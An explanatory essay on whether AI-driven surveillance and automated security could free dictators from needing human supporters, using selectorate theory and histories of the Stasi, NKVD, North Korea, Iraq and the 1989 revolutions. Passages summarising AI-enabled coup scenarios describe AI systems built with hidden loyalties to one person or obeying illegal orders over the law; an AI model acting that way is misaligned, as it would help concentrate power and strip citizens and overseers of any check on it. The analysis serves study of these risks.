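# Automated Surveillance and Security as a Substitute for Political Support

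## Why have rulers needed other people's support?

No dictator so far has ruled alone. Rulers have always needed people to report on the opposition, guard the palace, collect taxes and grow food, and those people can refuse, stall, desert or change sides. This gives them some leverage over the ruler, even where elections are fake and judges take orders. If machines did the same jobs and could not refuse, that leverage might disappear, and a government could stay in power with little regard for whether anyone supports it.

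"No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed," the political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in the passage that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one person kill anyone at the press of a button. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), she repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete within a few years. More than half a century later, people still fill the world's armies, which is a reason to be cautious about predicted dates, though the reasoning behind the forecast has held up better.

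### Four kinds of dependence and two threats

Rulers depend on other people for at least four kinds of work: watching, enforcing, administering and producing. Informants, censors and police clerks find out who opposes the regime (the ruler and the small group that governs with them), but an informant can lie, settle a private score or keep quiet. Soldiers, police and prison guards enforce the regime's orders, and they can refuse to shoot. Officials run the ministries, courts and tax offices, and one who dislikes an order rarely has to refuse it openly, because delay is usually enough. Most other people, including farmers, engineers and nurses, produce the output that the regime taxes or seizes, and they can strike, hide the harvest or emigrate.

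A machine may do one of these jobs well and be useless at another. Even if a camera network recognises every face in a crowd, somebody still has to make the arrests, and robot police would need fuel and spare parts that somebody has to produce. Success at watching doesn't settle any of the other three questions, though people who talk about a "surveillance state" often assume it does.

Rulers face threats from the masses and from the elites with whom they govern. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) calls the first the problem of authoritarian control and the second the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Elites here are the officers, senior officials, party leaders and owners of large firms whose position lets them help or remove a ruler. Historically, they have been the greater danger. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled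 Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

After the Arab Spring, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argued in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular protest was becoming a more common way for autocrats to fall, while coups accounted for a smaller share than during the Cold War. The two threats are connected. Protests are far more dangerous to a ruler when soldiers will not fire on the protesters, and a ruler who strengthens the army against protests also strengthens the people best placed to carry out a coup. Political scientists call this second problem the guardianship dilemma.

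### Repression, co-optation and legitimacy

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) reviews research on autocracies from the 1930s onward and groups the ways they last into three categories: repression, co-optation and legitimation.

Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions to punish people and deter others. It ranges from troops firing on demonstrators and police jailing party leaders to quieter measures such as surveillance, petty harassment and barring critics from jobs and universities. Gerschewski repeats a remark attributed to the French diplomat Talleyrand, that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them, and considers repression too burdensome a way to keep a regime stable in the long run.

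Co-optation gives people who could cause trouble something to lose, which ties them to the regime. Rulers can do this formally, with party posts and seats in a parliament, or informally, through patronage and corruption. Burma's military junta, for example, gave officers separate domains of activity that were rewarding enough to keep them loyal, let none of them grow too powerful, and collected incriminating evidence on them in case it needed to discipline one.

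Legitimation is the winning of support, which Gerschewski defines broadly as anything from active consent to mere toleration. People give some of this support in exchange for results, such as jobs and public order. The rest comes from ideology, religion, nationalism, a leader's charisma or fear of a foreign enemy. According to Gerschewski, people in Tunisia and Egypt had for years put up with their governments in return for tolerable economic conditions, and protested when they stopped believing in the bargain.

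Gerschewski admits that the evidence for legitimation is anecdotal. It is also hard to collect, since people under a dictatorship may display loyalty while privately opposing the regime (preference falsification), and the absence of protest is weak evidence of support where the police prevent protest.

In a later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski matched the three answers to three audiences. Rulers seek legitimacy among ordinary citizens, repress the organised opposition and co-opt rivals within the elite. In this scheme, legitimacy and co-optation are ways of getting people's consent. Repression can do without the consent of the people it targets, but it needs enforcers, who have to be paid or persuaded. It therefore moves the need for support from the public to the police and the army. Machines might fundamentally change this dependence on enforcers.

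The claim that surveillance reduces a ruler's dependence on other people is much easier to defend than the claim that it ends it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) argues that surveillance makes both repression and co-optation more precise and cheaper, because a government that knows who its opponents are can target its punishments and favours. This weakens Gerschewski's objection to rule by repression, which was partly about cost, but the ruler still depends on the police.

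### What support costs

Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to explain how much a ruler has to give away to stay in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed it at length in the book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). An earlier article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), has the central model, which describes every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is roughly a majority of voters. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W its central committee. In a junta, S is the officer corps and W is a critical group of generals and colonels.

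A set of lecture slides, the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), boils the theory down to a single round of play. The ruler has revenue R. A challenger appears and offers to spend all of it on a new coalition of W people, so that each would receive R/W. Nobody can be sure of a place in that coalition, though, because the challenger cannot commit in advance to who will be in it. Each member of the selectorate has a chance of W/S. The offer is therefore worth

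(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

to any one person. The ruler's present supporters already have their places, so the ruler only has to match that figure, plus a trifle, for each of them. With W supporters the total comes to R × W/S.

If a ruler has a revenue of 100, a winning coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 10,000, a challenger can promise 0.1 to each of 1,000 people. A supporter who defects has only a one in ten chance of being among them, so the promise is worth 0.01. The ruler pays each of the 1,000 supporters 0.01, or 10 in total, and keeps 90. If the winning coalition shrinks to 100, the challenger can promise each member ten times as much, but a defector is ten times less likely to be included, so the promise is still worth 0.01. The ruler now pays 1 in total and keeps 99. Each supporter receives the same amount as before, so the saving comes entirely from having fewer supporters.

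These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any actual regime. In the example, all supporters carry equal weight and receive equal pay, and the ruler falls if even one of them leaves. The ruler can spend money only on private payments. There is no revolt because people outside the selectorate cannot act, and no repression because nobody can threaten anyone.

In the fuller model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the contest repeats indefinitely, so supporters weigh future income as well as today's. The model also explains the uncertainty about places. Everyone has some personal or ideological affinity with each leader, and nobody learns whom a challenger favours until the challenger is in office. The most important addition is public goods, such as the rule of law or national defence, which benefit everybody whether or not they support the ruler.

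In their example, a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If the leader's coalition has 10 members, they would each rather take $100 in cash. In a coalition of 100, each member's share is only $10, so they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to a coalition of 50, whose members would get $20 each. On this view, rulers with large coalitions govern better because bribing that many people is a poor use of money.

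The University of Chicago version lets us see what this means for everyone else. Suppose a water system costs 5,000 and is worth 1 to each citizen, the ruler's revenue is 20,000 and the selectorate is 10,000. The challenger would build the system and distribute the rest, so each person would get water worth 1 and an expected 1.5 in cash, or 2.5 in total. A ruler with a coalition of 6,000 does best to build the system too and pay each supporter 1.5, which costs 14,000. A ruler with a coalition of 1,000 does better to pay each supporter 2.5 in cash and not build the system, which costs 2,500. This ruler keeps 11,500 more than the one with the large coalition, and citizens outside the coalition lose the water, which was their only benefit.

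This last step is contested. The political scientists Arena and Nicoletti show that the link from larger coalitions to more public goods depends on modelling choices that the theory's core assumptions do not justify. Leaders with large coalitions may instead provide club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude outsiders. Arena and Nicoletti would still emphasize the size of the winning coalition, so their criticism does not reject the basic idea that rulers must give supporters something in return. It does make it less certain what the public loses when the coalition shrinks.

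### How AI enters the argument

In selectorate theory's terms, the claim is that AI reduces W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. If a ruler needs 1,000 officers, police chiefs and senior officials, and machines can take over the work of 900 of them, the bill in the first example falls from 10 to 1. If machines can take over all of the work, the ruler has nobody left to pay and no self-interested reason left to provide water systems.

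Forethought argues that military force today requires soldiers, government action requires civil servants, and economic output requires a large workforce, and that these needs spread power through society whether or not the ruler wants to share it. AI systems that outperform the best human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, would make it technically possible to replace all three groups with systems loyal to one person.

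One of the report's scenarios shows how this could happen without anyone announcing a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, a government buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers, who are in a hurry, train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots may carry out an illegal order that many human soldiers would have refused. The whole army doesn't have to consist of robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Once in control, the new ruler could break strikes by replacing the strikers, and could eventually replace the human allies who helped in the takeover, so those allies have good reason to consider this risk beforehand.

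The argument rests on three conditions, and Forethought is fairly open about them. AI has to become much more capable than it was when the report appeared in April 2025. Governments and armies have to deploy it in the positions that matter. And it has to be loyal to the leader above the law. The report does not treat the third as the default, since there will be pressure, especially over military systems, to make AI follow laws and ethical norms. The worry is that a determined head of state, an emergency, or honest confusion about what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis could overcome that pressure. (A developer might also build in a hidden loyalty to somebody else entirely.)

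Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming a plot. They think states serve their citizens partly because of elections, and perhaps more because states need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. For instance, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

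The police and army connect a government to its people in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Because they can overthrow the government or stand by while others do, it cannot treat them too badly or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Soldiers and police can also use their own judgement and refuse particular orders, individually or as units. Automation weakens both connections. It could also weaken a government's financial dependence on its people if taxes on AI companies let the state fund itself without their work, as oil revenue does in what economists call rentier states. This can happen without anyone intending it, because military competition, cheaper administration and the wish for more obedient officials each give a government a reason to automate a little further.

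The two works differ over who ends up in charge. In the coup scenarios, one person rules and the machines obey. Kulveit and colleagues also describe politicians who rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, and even on what the law is, until the politicians no longer really make the important decisions. They note that AI officials would not build rival power bases or take bribes, but only "if successfully controlled". A ruler who no longer needs the generals but cannot control the machines is still not independent. If a few specialists control the machines for the ruler, the ruler depends on them instead, and the selectorate formula gives a rough idea of how large that problem is.

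The amount the ruler pays depends on W/S, so automation's effects on both W and S matter. The table applies the formula to a revenue of 100.

| Situation | W | S | Paid to each supporter | Total paid | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 90 |
| Fewer supporters needed, same pool of replacements | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 99 |
| Fewer supporters needed, smaller pool | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
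| Ten engineers control the system, twelve people could do the job | 10 | 12 | 8.3 | 83 | 17 |

If machines replace the officers and most of those who could have taken a disloyal officer's place, the ruler saves nothing. If power comes to rest on ten engineers who are almost impossible to replace, the ruler must pay them an enormous amount. The last row should be read with caution, because it assumes that the engineers could install a challenger who then commands the entire revenue, and that the ruler cannot frighten them. Still, it suggests that a fall in W does not always save the ruler money. A small coalition is cheap when its members are easy to replace, and the people who maintain a complicated security system may be hard to replace.

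### What would count against the claim

Two claims about automated surveillance and security are often made together. The weaker claim is that machines let a ruler get by with less support, and almost any saving in police time is evidence for it. The stronger claim is that a ruler could keep power, take most of a country's output and direct daily life with hardly anyone's support. That would require machines to do all four kinds of work well enough, since a group that the ruler cannot replace in even one of them may still have bargaining power.

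The strong claim would be doubtful if surveillance systems kept missing opponents who hide their views, or produced so many false alarms that the police had to go back to informants. It would also be doubtful if automated forces needed many mechanics, operators and commanders, any of whom could refuse to act in a crisis, or if rulers who automated their ministries then hired as many trusted people to check the machines as the machines had replaced. And if output collapsed wherever people worked unwillingly and machines could not replace them, producers would keep their leverage over rulers even if policing were automated.

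Testing the claim on whole regimes is harder, because no government publishes the size of its winning coalition, W. After a ruler falls, a defender of selectorate theory can always say that the coalition was larger than it looked. Rulers' behavior is safer evidence. If the governments with the most automated security keep giving their officers the same privileges and their citizens the same subsidies as before, those governments presumably still think they need both groups' support. The clearest counterexample to the claim would be a ruler with a largely automated security force who fell because its operators switched it off.

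Evidence from present-day regimes can test only part of this, since none yet meets the conditions that Forethought sets out. Dictators court their generals today, but a future dictator who meets those conditions may not have to. To meet them, though, that dictator will first need the cooperation of officers and officials who can see that machines will take their jobs.

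## How much support did the most coercive states of the past still need?

East Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin, North Korea and Ba'athist Iraq came about as close as any modern states to ruling without their people's consent. All four still needed a great many people to watch the population and enforce orders. The states differed in how many of these people they used, how they kept them obedient, and what happened when they stopped obeying.

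### Officers and informants

The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants by 1988, according to the BStU, the agency that looked after its files. In a country of about 16.7 million people, that is about one staff member for every 180 inhabitants and one informant for every 90. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives a figure of 142,000 informants during the 1980s. The two counts probably differ partly because they include different categories of informant.

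Stasi officers chose their informants and generally turned volunteers away. Some people agreed out of conviction and others for help with their careers, and officers rarely forced anyone. An informant kept an ordinary job, regularly met an officer in secret, and reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends.

Few governments have used so many staff to watch their people. In *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), Greitens calculated the number of inhabitants per member of the internal security services. The table lists these ratios alongside the other points of comparison.

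| State | Inhabitants per security officer | Recruits and rewards | Who watched the watchers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 166 (67 with informants) | Party loyalists as officers; citizens informing from conviction or for career favours | Party leaders, through one ministry | Collapsed in 1989–90 |
| Soviet Union | 5,830 | Party recruits, promoted into posts that purges had emptied | Stalin, the party and ambitious deputies | Outlived Stalin by 38 years |
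| North Korea | 124 (40 with informants) | Families with a loyal record; status, housing and rations | The party and several rival agencies | Still in power |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 5,090 | Relatives and men from Saddam's home region; money and privileges | Rival agencies and Saddam's family | Fell to a US-led invasion in 2003 |

The ratios are not directly comparable. Those for Iraq and the Soviet Union appear to leave out informants, and in Iraq members of the Ba'ath Party did much of the surveillance in schools, offices and neighbourhoods. The Soviet figure is undated but consistent with staffing in the 1930s. In *Les transformations du personnel des organes de sécurité soviétiques, 1922-1953*, Petrov (2001) counts 23,857 state security employees outside headquarters in March 1937, or about one for every 6,800 Soviet citizens.

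That small force, part of a ministry called the NKVD, led one of the most violent campaigns any government has carried out against its own people. It arrested about 1.7 million people in 1937 and 1938 and executed more than 700,000 of them, according to Meduza's *Questions you're too embarrassed to ask about Stalin's Great Terror* (2017). Three-quarters of its operational staff had only an elementary education in 1935. Finding particular opponents takes many informants and a lot of careful paperwork, and in its largest operations the NKVD hardly tried, since Moscow gave each region quotas of people to arrest and shoot. The number of watchers is therefore a poor guide to how brutal a regime is, and a better guide to whether it can pick out the people it fears and leave everyone else alone.

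### Stalin's purges of the police

Stalin needed the NKVD to govern, but he could replace almost anyone in it. In September 1936 he dismissed its chief, Genrikh Yagoda, in a telegram from a holiday resort, complaining that the police were four years late in exposing a supposed conspiracy. The new chief, Nikolai Yezhov, was a party official who brought in trusted acquaintances and used them to purge Yagoda's associates.

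*Stalin's Loyal Executioner*, a biography of Yezhov, follows the purge almost week by week. In March 1937 Yezhov told a meeting of officers that the service needed "purging, purging, and again purging", and ten days later he had Yagoda arrested. One provincial chief shot himself on 4 April. An assistant head of counter-espionage jumped out of a window on 17 April. The department's head, L. G. Mironov, helped interrogate Yagoda and was in prison by mid-June.

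Yezhov did not last much longer. *Watching the Watchers* (Thomson, 2024) recounts how his deputy, Lavrentii Beria, undermined him from inside the agency and took over in 1938. Stalin eventually had both Yagoda and Yezhov shot.

Petrov's figures indicate the turnover in the NKVD's leadership. In October 1936, 97 of its 110 leading officials had been born before 1901, compared with only 31 of 153 in July 1939. The 16 Poles, Latvians and Germans who had been among the leaders in 1936 were also gone by then. The party's Central Committee filled the gaps with officials from the party and the economy. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, found that within two years the regime also arrested almost two thirds of the 1,863 army officers who had held general-grade ranks in 1936, and executed almost half.

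Stalin's security officers had weapons, prisons and secret files that they could have used against him, but an officer who thought of resisting could not know which colleagues would report it. Every arrest also opened a post that somebody junior wanted. Selectorate theory predicts roughly this, since a leader can give supporters less when many others could replace them. The human rights society Memorial has listed 39,950 people who held state security ranks between 1935 and early 1941, according to Interfax's *Memorial publishes on its site list of almost 40,000 NKVD officials* (2016). The service had about 23,000 operational staff in mid-1935. Some of the difference reflects growth in the service, but Stalin clearly had plenty of replacements.

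### Guarding against coups or crowds

Most dictators have been unable or unwilling to execute their police chiefs every two years, and have more often protected themselves through the way they organise the security services. Greitens argues that they must choose between guarding against a coup and guarding against a popular uprising. The best protection against a coup is to have several competing agencies, staffed from a narrow and trusted part of society, so that no single one can seize power. A single agency with a clear chain of command and recruits from across society is better at preventing an uprising. Rulers organise the services against whichever threat looks worse when they take power.

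The choice matters to ordinary people because it affects what the police know. Rival agencies don't share information, and officers from one region or sect have few contacts in the others. They notice opposition late, cannot tell who is behind it, and have a strong incentive to prove their zeal with violence. A single agency with informants everywhere can act early and quietly. Greitens gives the example of Chile, where the junta killed more than 1,800 people in 1973, when the services were fragmented, but about 100 a year after 1977, when a unified agency took over. By then, however, the junta had killed, jailed or driven out many of the opponents it feared most.

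Saddam Hussein organised Iraq's security forces to prevent coups. Iraq had four intelligence agencies and four armed organisations outside the regular army. Only Saddam coordinated them, and his relatives or men from the area around Tikrit held the important posts. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, retreating conscripts joined an uprising in the south, Kurds rose in the north, and the government lost most of its provinces within weeks. The Republican Guard stayed loyal and retook them, killing tens of thousands of people. A ruler can evidently survive the defection of much of an army if the best-armed part stays loyal.

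The political scientist Lisa Blaydes, who used the Ba'ath Party's files for *State of Repression* (2018), also links the Iraqi state's violence to its lack of information. When officials could not identify individual offenders, they punished families, villages and whole communities. This gave people who might have stayed neutral a reason to side with their own group against the state.

In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (2019), Feaver, Brooks and colleagues doubt that the choice is as stark as Greitens makes it. Brooks points out that Hosni Mubarak kept Egypt's army loyal for three decades through a bargain with its officers, and that communist parties in Eastern Europe prevented coups by monitoring a centralised security apparatus. Such rulers may look unafraid of coups only because they have found another way to prevent them. Wright objects that security officers can anticipate a ruler's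 precautions and act first.

East Germany fits Brooks's point well. Erich Mielke ran the Stasi from 1957 until November 1989, and a tenure that long would have been unthinkable under Stalin. Thomson thinks the party's leaders kept the Stasi under control throughout, but some of the accounts that Lichter and colleagues draw on suggest that the Politburo, the party's top committee, hardly supervised it. Mielke sat on the Politburo for much of that time, so the two views may differ less than they seem to.

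### Human control in North Korea

North Korea has more security officers and informants per head than East Germany had. Every household also belongs to a neighbourhood unit, or *inminban*, of roughly 20 to 40 families. The head of the unit, usually a woman, keeps track of who lives there, registers overnight guests, organises unpaid work and reports to the police. Most adults attend regular meetings where they criticise themselves and one another.

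In North Korea, a family's political record, or *songbun*, largely determines what it can lose. Officials sort families into three broad groups, often translated as core, wavering and hostile, according to what their ancestors did under Japanese rule and in the Korean War. A good record helps a person to live in Pyongyang, attend a good university and join the party, but a relative's offence can ruin that record. For decades the state also handed out most of the food, in amounts that depended on a person's job, so leaving an assigned workplace meant losing rations as well as wages.

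North Korea's ration system broke down in the mid-1990s. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from several hundred thousand to more than two million. The regime no longer supplied much of the population with the food it had promised, but no revolt came close to overthrowing it. People survived by trading in private markets, and many of the officials who should have stopped them took bribes instead. The bribes made these officials less reliable but gave them a new reason to keep their posts.

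North Korea is probably the best evidence that a government can survive losing what Gerschewski calls performance-based support. It kept some people's support by continuing to favour the capital, the senior ranks and the security services, and foreign food aid helped. Its rulers seem to worry more about the elite than about the public. In 2013 Kim Jong Un ordered the execution of Jang Song-thaek, his uncle by marriage and one of the country's most powerful officials. In the roundtable, Jackson applies Greitens's argument to North Korea and concludes that the regime may be more vulnerable to a coup, and less vulnerable to an uprising, than many outsiders believe. Much of what outsiders know about daily life there comes from people who fled, mostly from provinces near the Chinese border, so it may not describe Pyongyang well.

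### What the Stasi achieved

In June 1953 strikes and demonstrations spread across East Germany, and Soviet troops put them down. According to *A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021), the uprising would arguably have ended the dictatorship if the Soviets had not intervened. Thomson explains that East German leaders, like Hungary's in 1956, turned to the Soviet army because they feared their own forces would refuse orders.

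The Stasi grew ninefold, from about 0.6 officers per thousand inhabitants at the time to about 5.4 by 1988. Thomson attributes this growth to the united leadership around Walter Ulbricht, which survived Stalin's death and purged its rivals. In Poland, where the leadership changed and split into factions, politicians kept the secret police weaker. If Thomson is right, a ruler needs a good deal of elite support to build a large surveillance system.

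With a few exceptions, the Stasi managed to isolate East Germany's dissidents, and it preferred to do so without arrests. Officers spread rumours about them with enough truth to be believable, had them kept out of university or passed over for promotion, and made trouble for their relatives. People knew there were informants but not who they were, so they talked politics only with those they trusted.

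Lichter and colleagues tried to measure what this did to people in the long run. A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informants to places that were already unusual. They therefore used an oddity of the system. Berlin decided almost everything in East Germany, but the Stasi's district offices ran their own surveillance, so the density of informants could change at a district border where other policies did not. The study compares people from neighbouring counties on opposite sides of such borders:

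outcome = β × informant density + effect shared by the two counties + controls + error

The coefficient β is the effect of surveillance. As a further safeguard, Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's informant density from the average of the other counties in its district. That average reflects how keen the district office was on using informants and excludes anything specific to the county.

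On average, 0.38% of a county's people were active informants, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. The outcomes come from a survey begun in East Germany in June 1990, which followed the same people for up to 20 years, wherever they moved. One standard deviation more informants, or about 0.14% of the population, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 of a standard deviation, made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and reduced their interest in politics. It also cut monthly income by €84, or 5% to 6%, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

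The trust result depends heavily on the border design. Across all counties, trust was slightly higher where there were more informants, and it was lower only when neighbouring counties were compared. Lichter and colleagues suspect this is because the Stasi concentrated on places where people trusted one another. In support of the design, they found no differences between the paired counties in voting, religion or employment in the 1920s and 1930s. Turnout was already lower in the more heavily watched counties in 1990, two years before people could read their files, so the damage does not seem to come from learning who had informed on them.

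Distrust of this kind presumably helped the regime, since strangers who suspect each other find it hard to organise, but it also made people poorer. It is uncertain whether cameras and software would have the same effect, because much of the harm in East Germany came from the thought that a friend might be reporting, and being watched by a camera does not involve betrayal by a friend.

### Leipzig and Bucharest, 1989

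On Monday 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the centre of Leipzig, where some 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the factory militias were waiting for them. A militia commander had threatened in the local newspaper to stop "counter-revolution" by force of arms, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. The authorities had plenty of information, because the marches followed weekly prayers at St Nicholas Church, which the Stasi had watched for years. That afternoon the party sent hundreds of its own members to fill the pews.

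The difficulty was deciding what to do. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other local figures and three district party secretaries issued an appeal for calm, which the city's loudspeakers broadcast. Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting district head, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, promised to call back. Hackenberg still had no answer as the crowd approached, and he told the forces to hold back unless the marchers attacked them. Krenz called back to approve the decision after the danger had passed.

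Nobody in Leipzig gave an order to shoot, so the forces there never had to refuse one. But some militiamen had stayed away, and officials could not be sure what the rest would do against a crowd almost nine times their number. They also could not count on Soviet troops to rescue them, as in 1953, because Mikhail Gorbachev kept the troops in East Germany in their barracks. Nine days after the protest, the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Thousands of trained and armed Stasi officers let protesters occupy the agency's Erfurt office on 4 December and storm its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

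In Romania, soldiers and police did shoot, killing dozens of people on 17 December 1989 in the city of Timișoara, where protests had begun over the eviction of a Hungarian pastor. Three days later striking workers filled the streets and the troops there withdrew. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's ruler since 1965, called a rally in Bucharest on 21 December to show that the public was still loyal. The crowd jeered on live television, and that night the security forces killed about 50 more people.

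The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. Officially it was suicide, but many soldiers believed that Ceaușescu had him killed for refusing to fire on the crowds. General Victor Stănculescu, who replaced Milea, sent the troops back to barracks, and units in the capital began to side with the protesters. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter from the roof of the party headquarters. Soldiers captured him within hours, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day.

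According to Thomson, East Germany and Romania were the two regimes in the region whose leaders kept control of the secret police after 1953 and continued to expand it. Poland had a much weaker secret police, faced a mass opposition movement for years, and also fell in 1989. All three regimes lost Soviet backing at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of surveillance. But it suggests that a large secret police can keep an opposition small and scattered for decades without making the army any more willing to shoot once a crowd has formed.

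### Cooperation without approval

These states seem to have had little voluntary support. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and departures fell to a low level only when the Berlin Wall went up. In the free election of March 1990, the renamed ruling party won about 16% of the vote. It might have done better before the regime collapsed, but hardly well enough to govern by consent. Yet it had ruled for 40 years, and North Korea's rulers have held power for nearly 80.

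The most coercive states of the past needed large numbers of helpers, and this matters more for automation than their lack of popularity. They ruled unwilling publics without automation, so a future dictator who ruled one would be doing nothing new. But they could not rule without their helpers' cooperation, which people gave in return for wages, promotion or a flat in the capital, or out of fear of what would happen if they refused. Automation is supposed to replace that cooperation.

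The number of people these states relied on exaggerates how much leverage those people had, however. Any one of East Germany's 189,000 informants could have stopped reporting without the government noticing much, and Stalin could replace a whole generation of police chiefs. The people with leverage were those the ruler could not replace in time. Even if software had done the work of every informant in Leipzig, Hackenberg would still have had the same 8,000 men and the same unanswered telephone call. In Bucharest, Ceaușescu had a few hours to find a general who would keep the troops on the streets, and he chose one who did not.

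## Can machines find a regime's opponents?

Machines have taken over more of the watching than of the other three kinds of work that rulers need done. Software can pick a wanted person's face out of a crowd and read far more than any secret police force could, but it is much worse at identifying whom the police should be looking for.

### From the camera to the police officer

In automated surveillance, machines collect and interpret data on people, and humans read little or none of it. The data comes from sources such as the cameras people pass and the phones and payment apps they use. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025).

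A recording is of little use until somebody knows whose it is, so software links each record to one identity through a face, a phone number, a number plate or a login. For example, using an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service may be enough to connect the account to a home address (Ball, 2026, *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*).

Models then transcribe calls, sort posts by topic, recognise faces and ways of walking, and detect when a crowd forms. The system gives people scores or applies rules to them, and it issues an alert when someone's score passes a threshold or their behaviour breaks a rule. Usually a police officer has to act on the alert, though a machine can cancel a train ticket by itself.

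Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If the software has linked a phone to the wrong person, even a perfect reading of its messages will incriminate that person. A system can also be advanced at one step and crude at another. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from six countries, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which Chinese police use against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The platform combines biometric, medical, utility and location records with a database of second-hand cars. Its cameras use sophisticated image recognition, but simple rules, rather than a model's predictions, determine whom the police detain.

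### What changed when models could read

For decades states could record far more than they could read. Ball, who reported on Edward Snowden's leaks for the *Guardian*, recalls that the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass collection but could show Congress only one result, the discovery of an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab.

Chinese internet companies had a similar problem with censorship. Their filters compared messages with lists of banned words, and users got round the lists with puns. The Chinese for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship, sounds almost the same as the Chinese for "river crab", so people wrote "river crab" instead. As The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* explains, only a human moderator knew enough context to catch this. Newer AI models can follow sarcasm, transcribe voice messages and read upside-down text in a noisy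 image.

A dataset that came to light in early 2025 gives some idea of how companies use these models. China Media Project (2025), a research group, examined part of several hundred gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. Every article came with an instruction for a language model to sort it into one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring". Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. Operators can make a language model look for a new topic by rewriting a sentence, whereas an older classifier would have needed many labelled examples. Nobody has established who compiled the dataset, or whether a government agency chose the categories.

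Human censors still have work. In *The party's AI*, for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for content reviewers. They found that AI now does much of the reviewing and can delete a banned post within seconds, but that companies still want people for cultural and political judgement. They expect this need to shrink. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a growing market for human censors, in badly paid, labour-intensive jobs. The Insider states more confidently that China no longer needs large numbers of moderators, but it gives no staffing figures, so the job advertisements are probably better evidence.

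Language also limits what machines can detect. Commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. According to Ryan and colleagues, the Chinese state is therefore paying for models in minority languages to monitor the people who speak them.

Some users have asked ChatGPT for help with plans for these systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other sites for political and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, was drafting a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of journeys by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI banned both users but could not confirm that anyone had built or used either tool. In a later case, the account of a person associated with Chinese law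 enforcement contained reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

Russia has made less progress. The Insider reports that only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI in May 2026. The FSB, the domestic security service, ordered a system called Pauk ("spider") to read the news, pick out activists and forecast protests. The contractor could not make it work, and duty officers still write the daily summaries themselves. However, Russian software does transcribe tapped phone calls in real time, which removes one of the secret police's most tedious jobs.

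### The price of reading everything

East Germany shows how much cheaper reading has become. Suppose that each of its roughly 17 million people produced 13,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of words in which language models process text, and 13,000 of them make about 10,000 English words, enough for a day's messages and a good deal of transcribed conversation. At $0.10 per million tokens, about what the smallest commercial models cost in 2025, the sum is

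17,000,000 × 13,000 = 221 billion tokens a day

221,000 million-token units × $0.10 = $22,100 a day

or about $8 million a year. A secret police force would probably want a better model than that. The Insider puts the difference between Chinese and American models at $4.40 against $25. It doesn't give a unit, but developers normally quote prices per million tokens.

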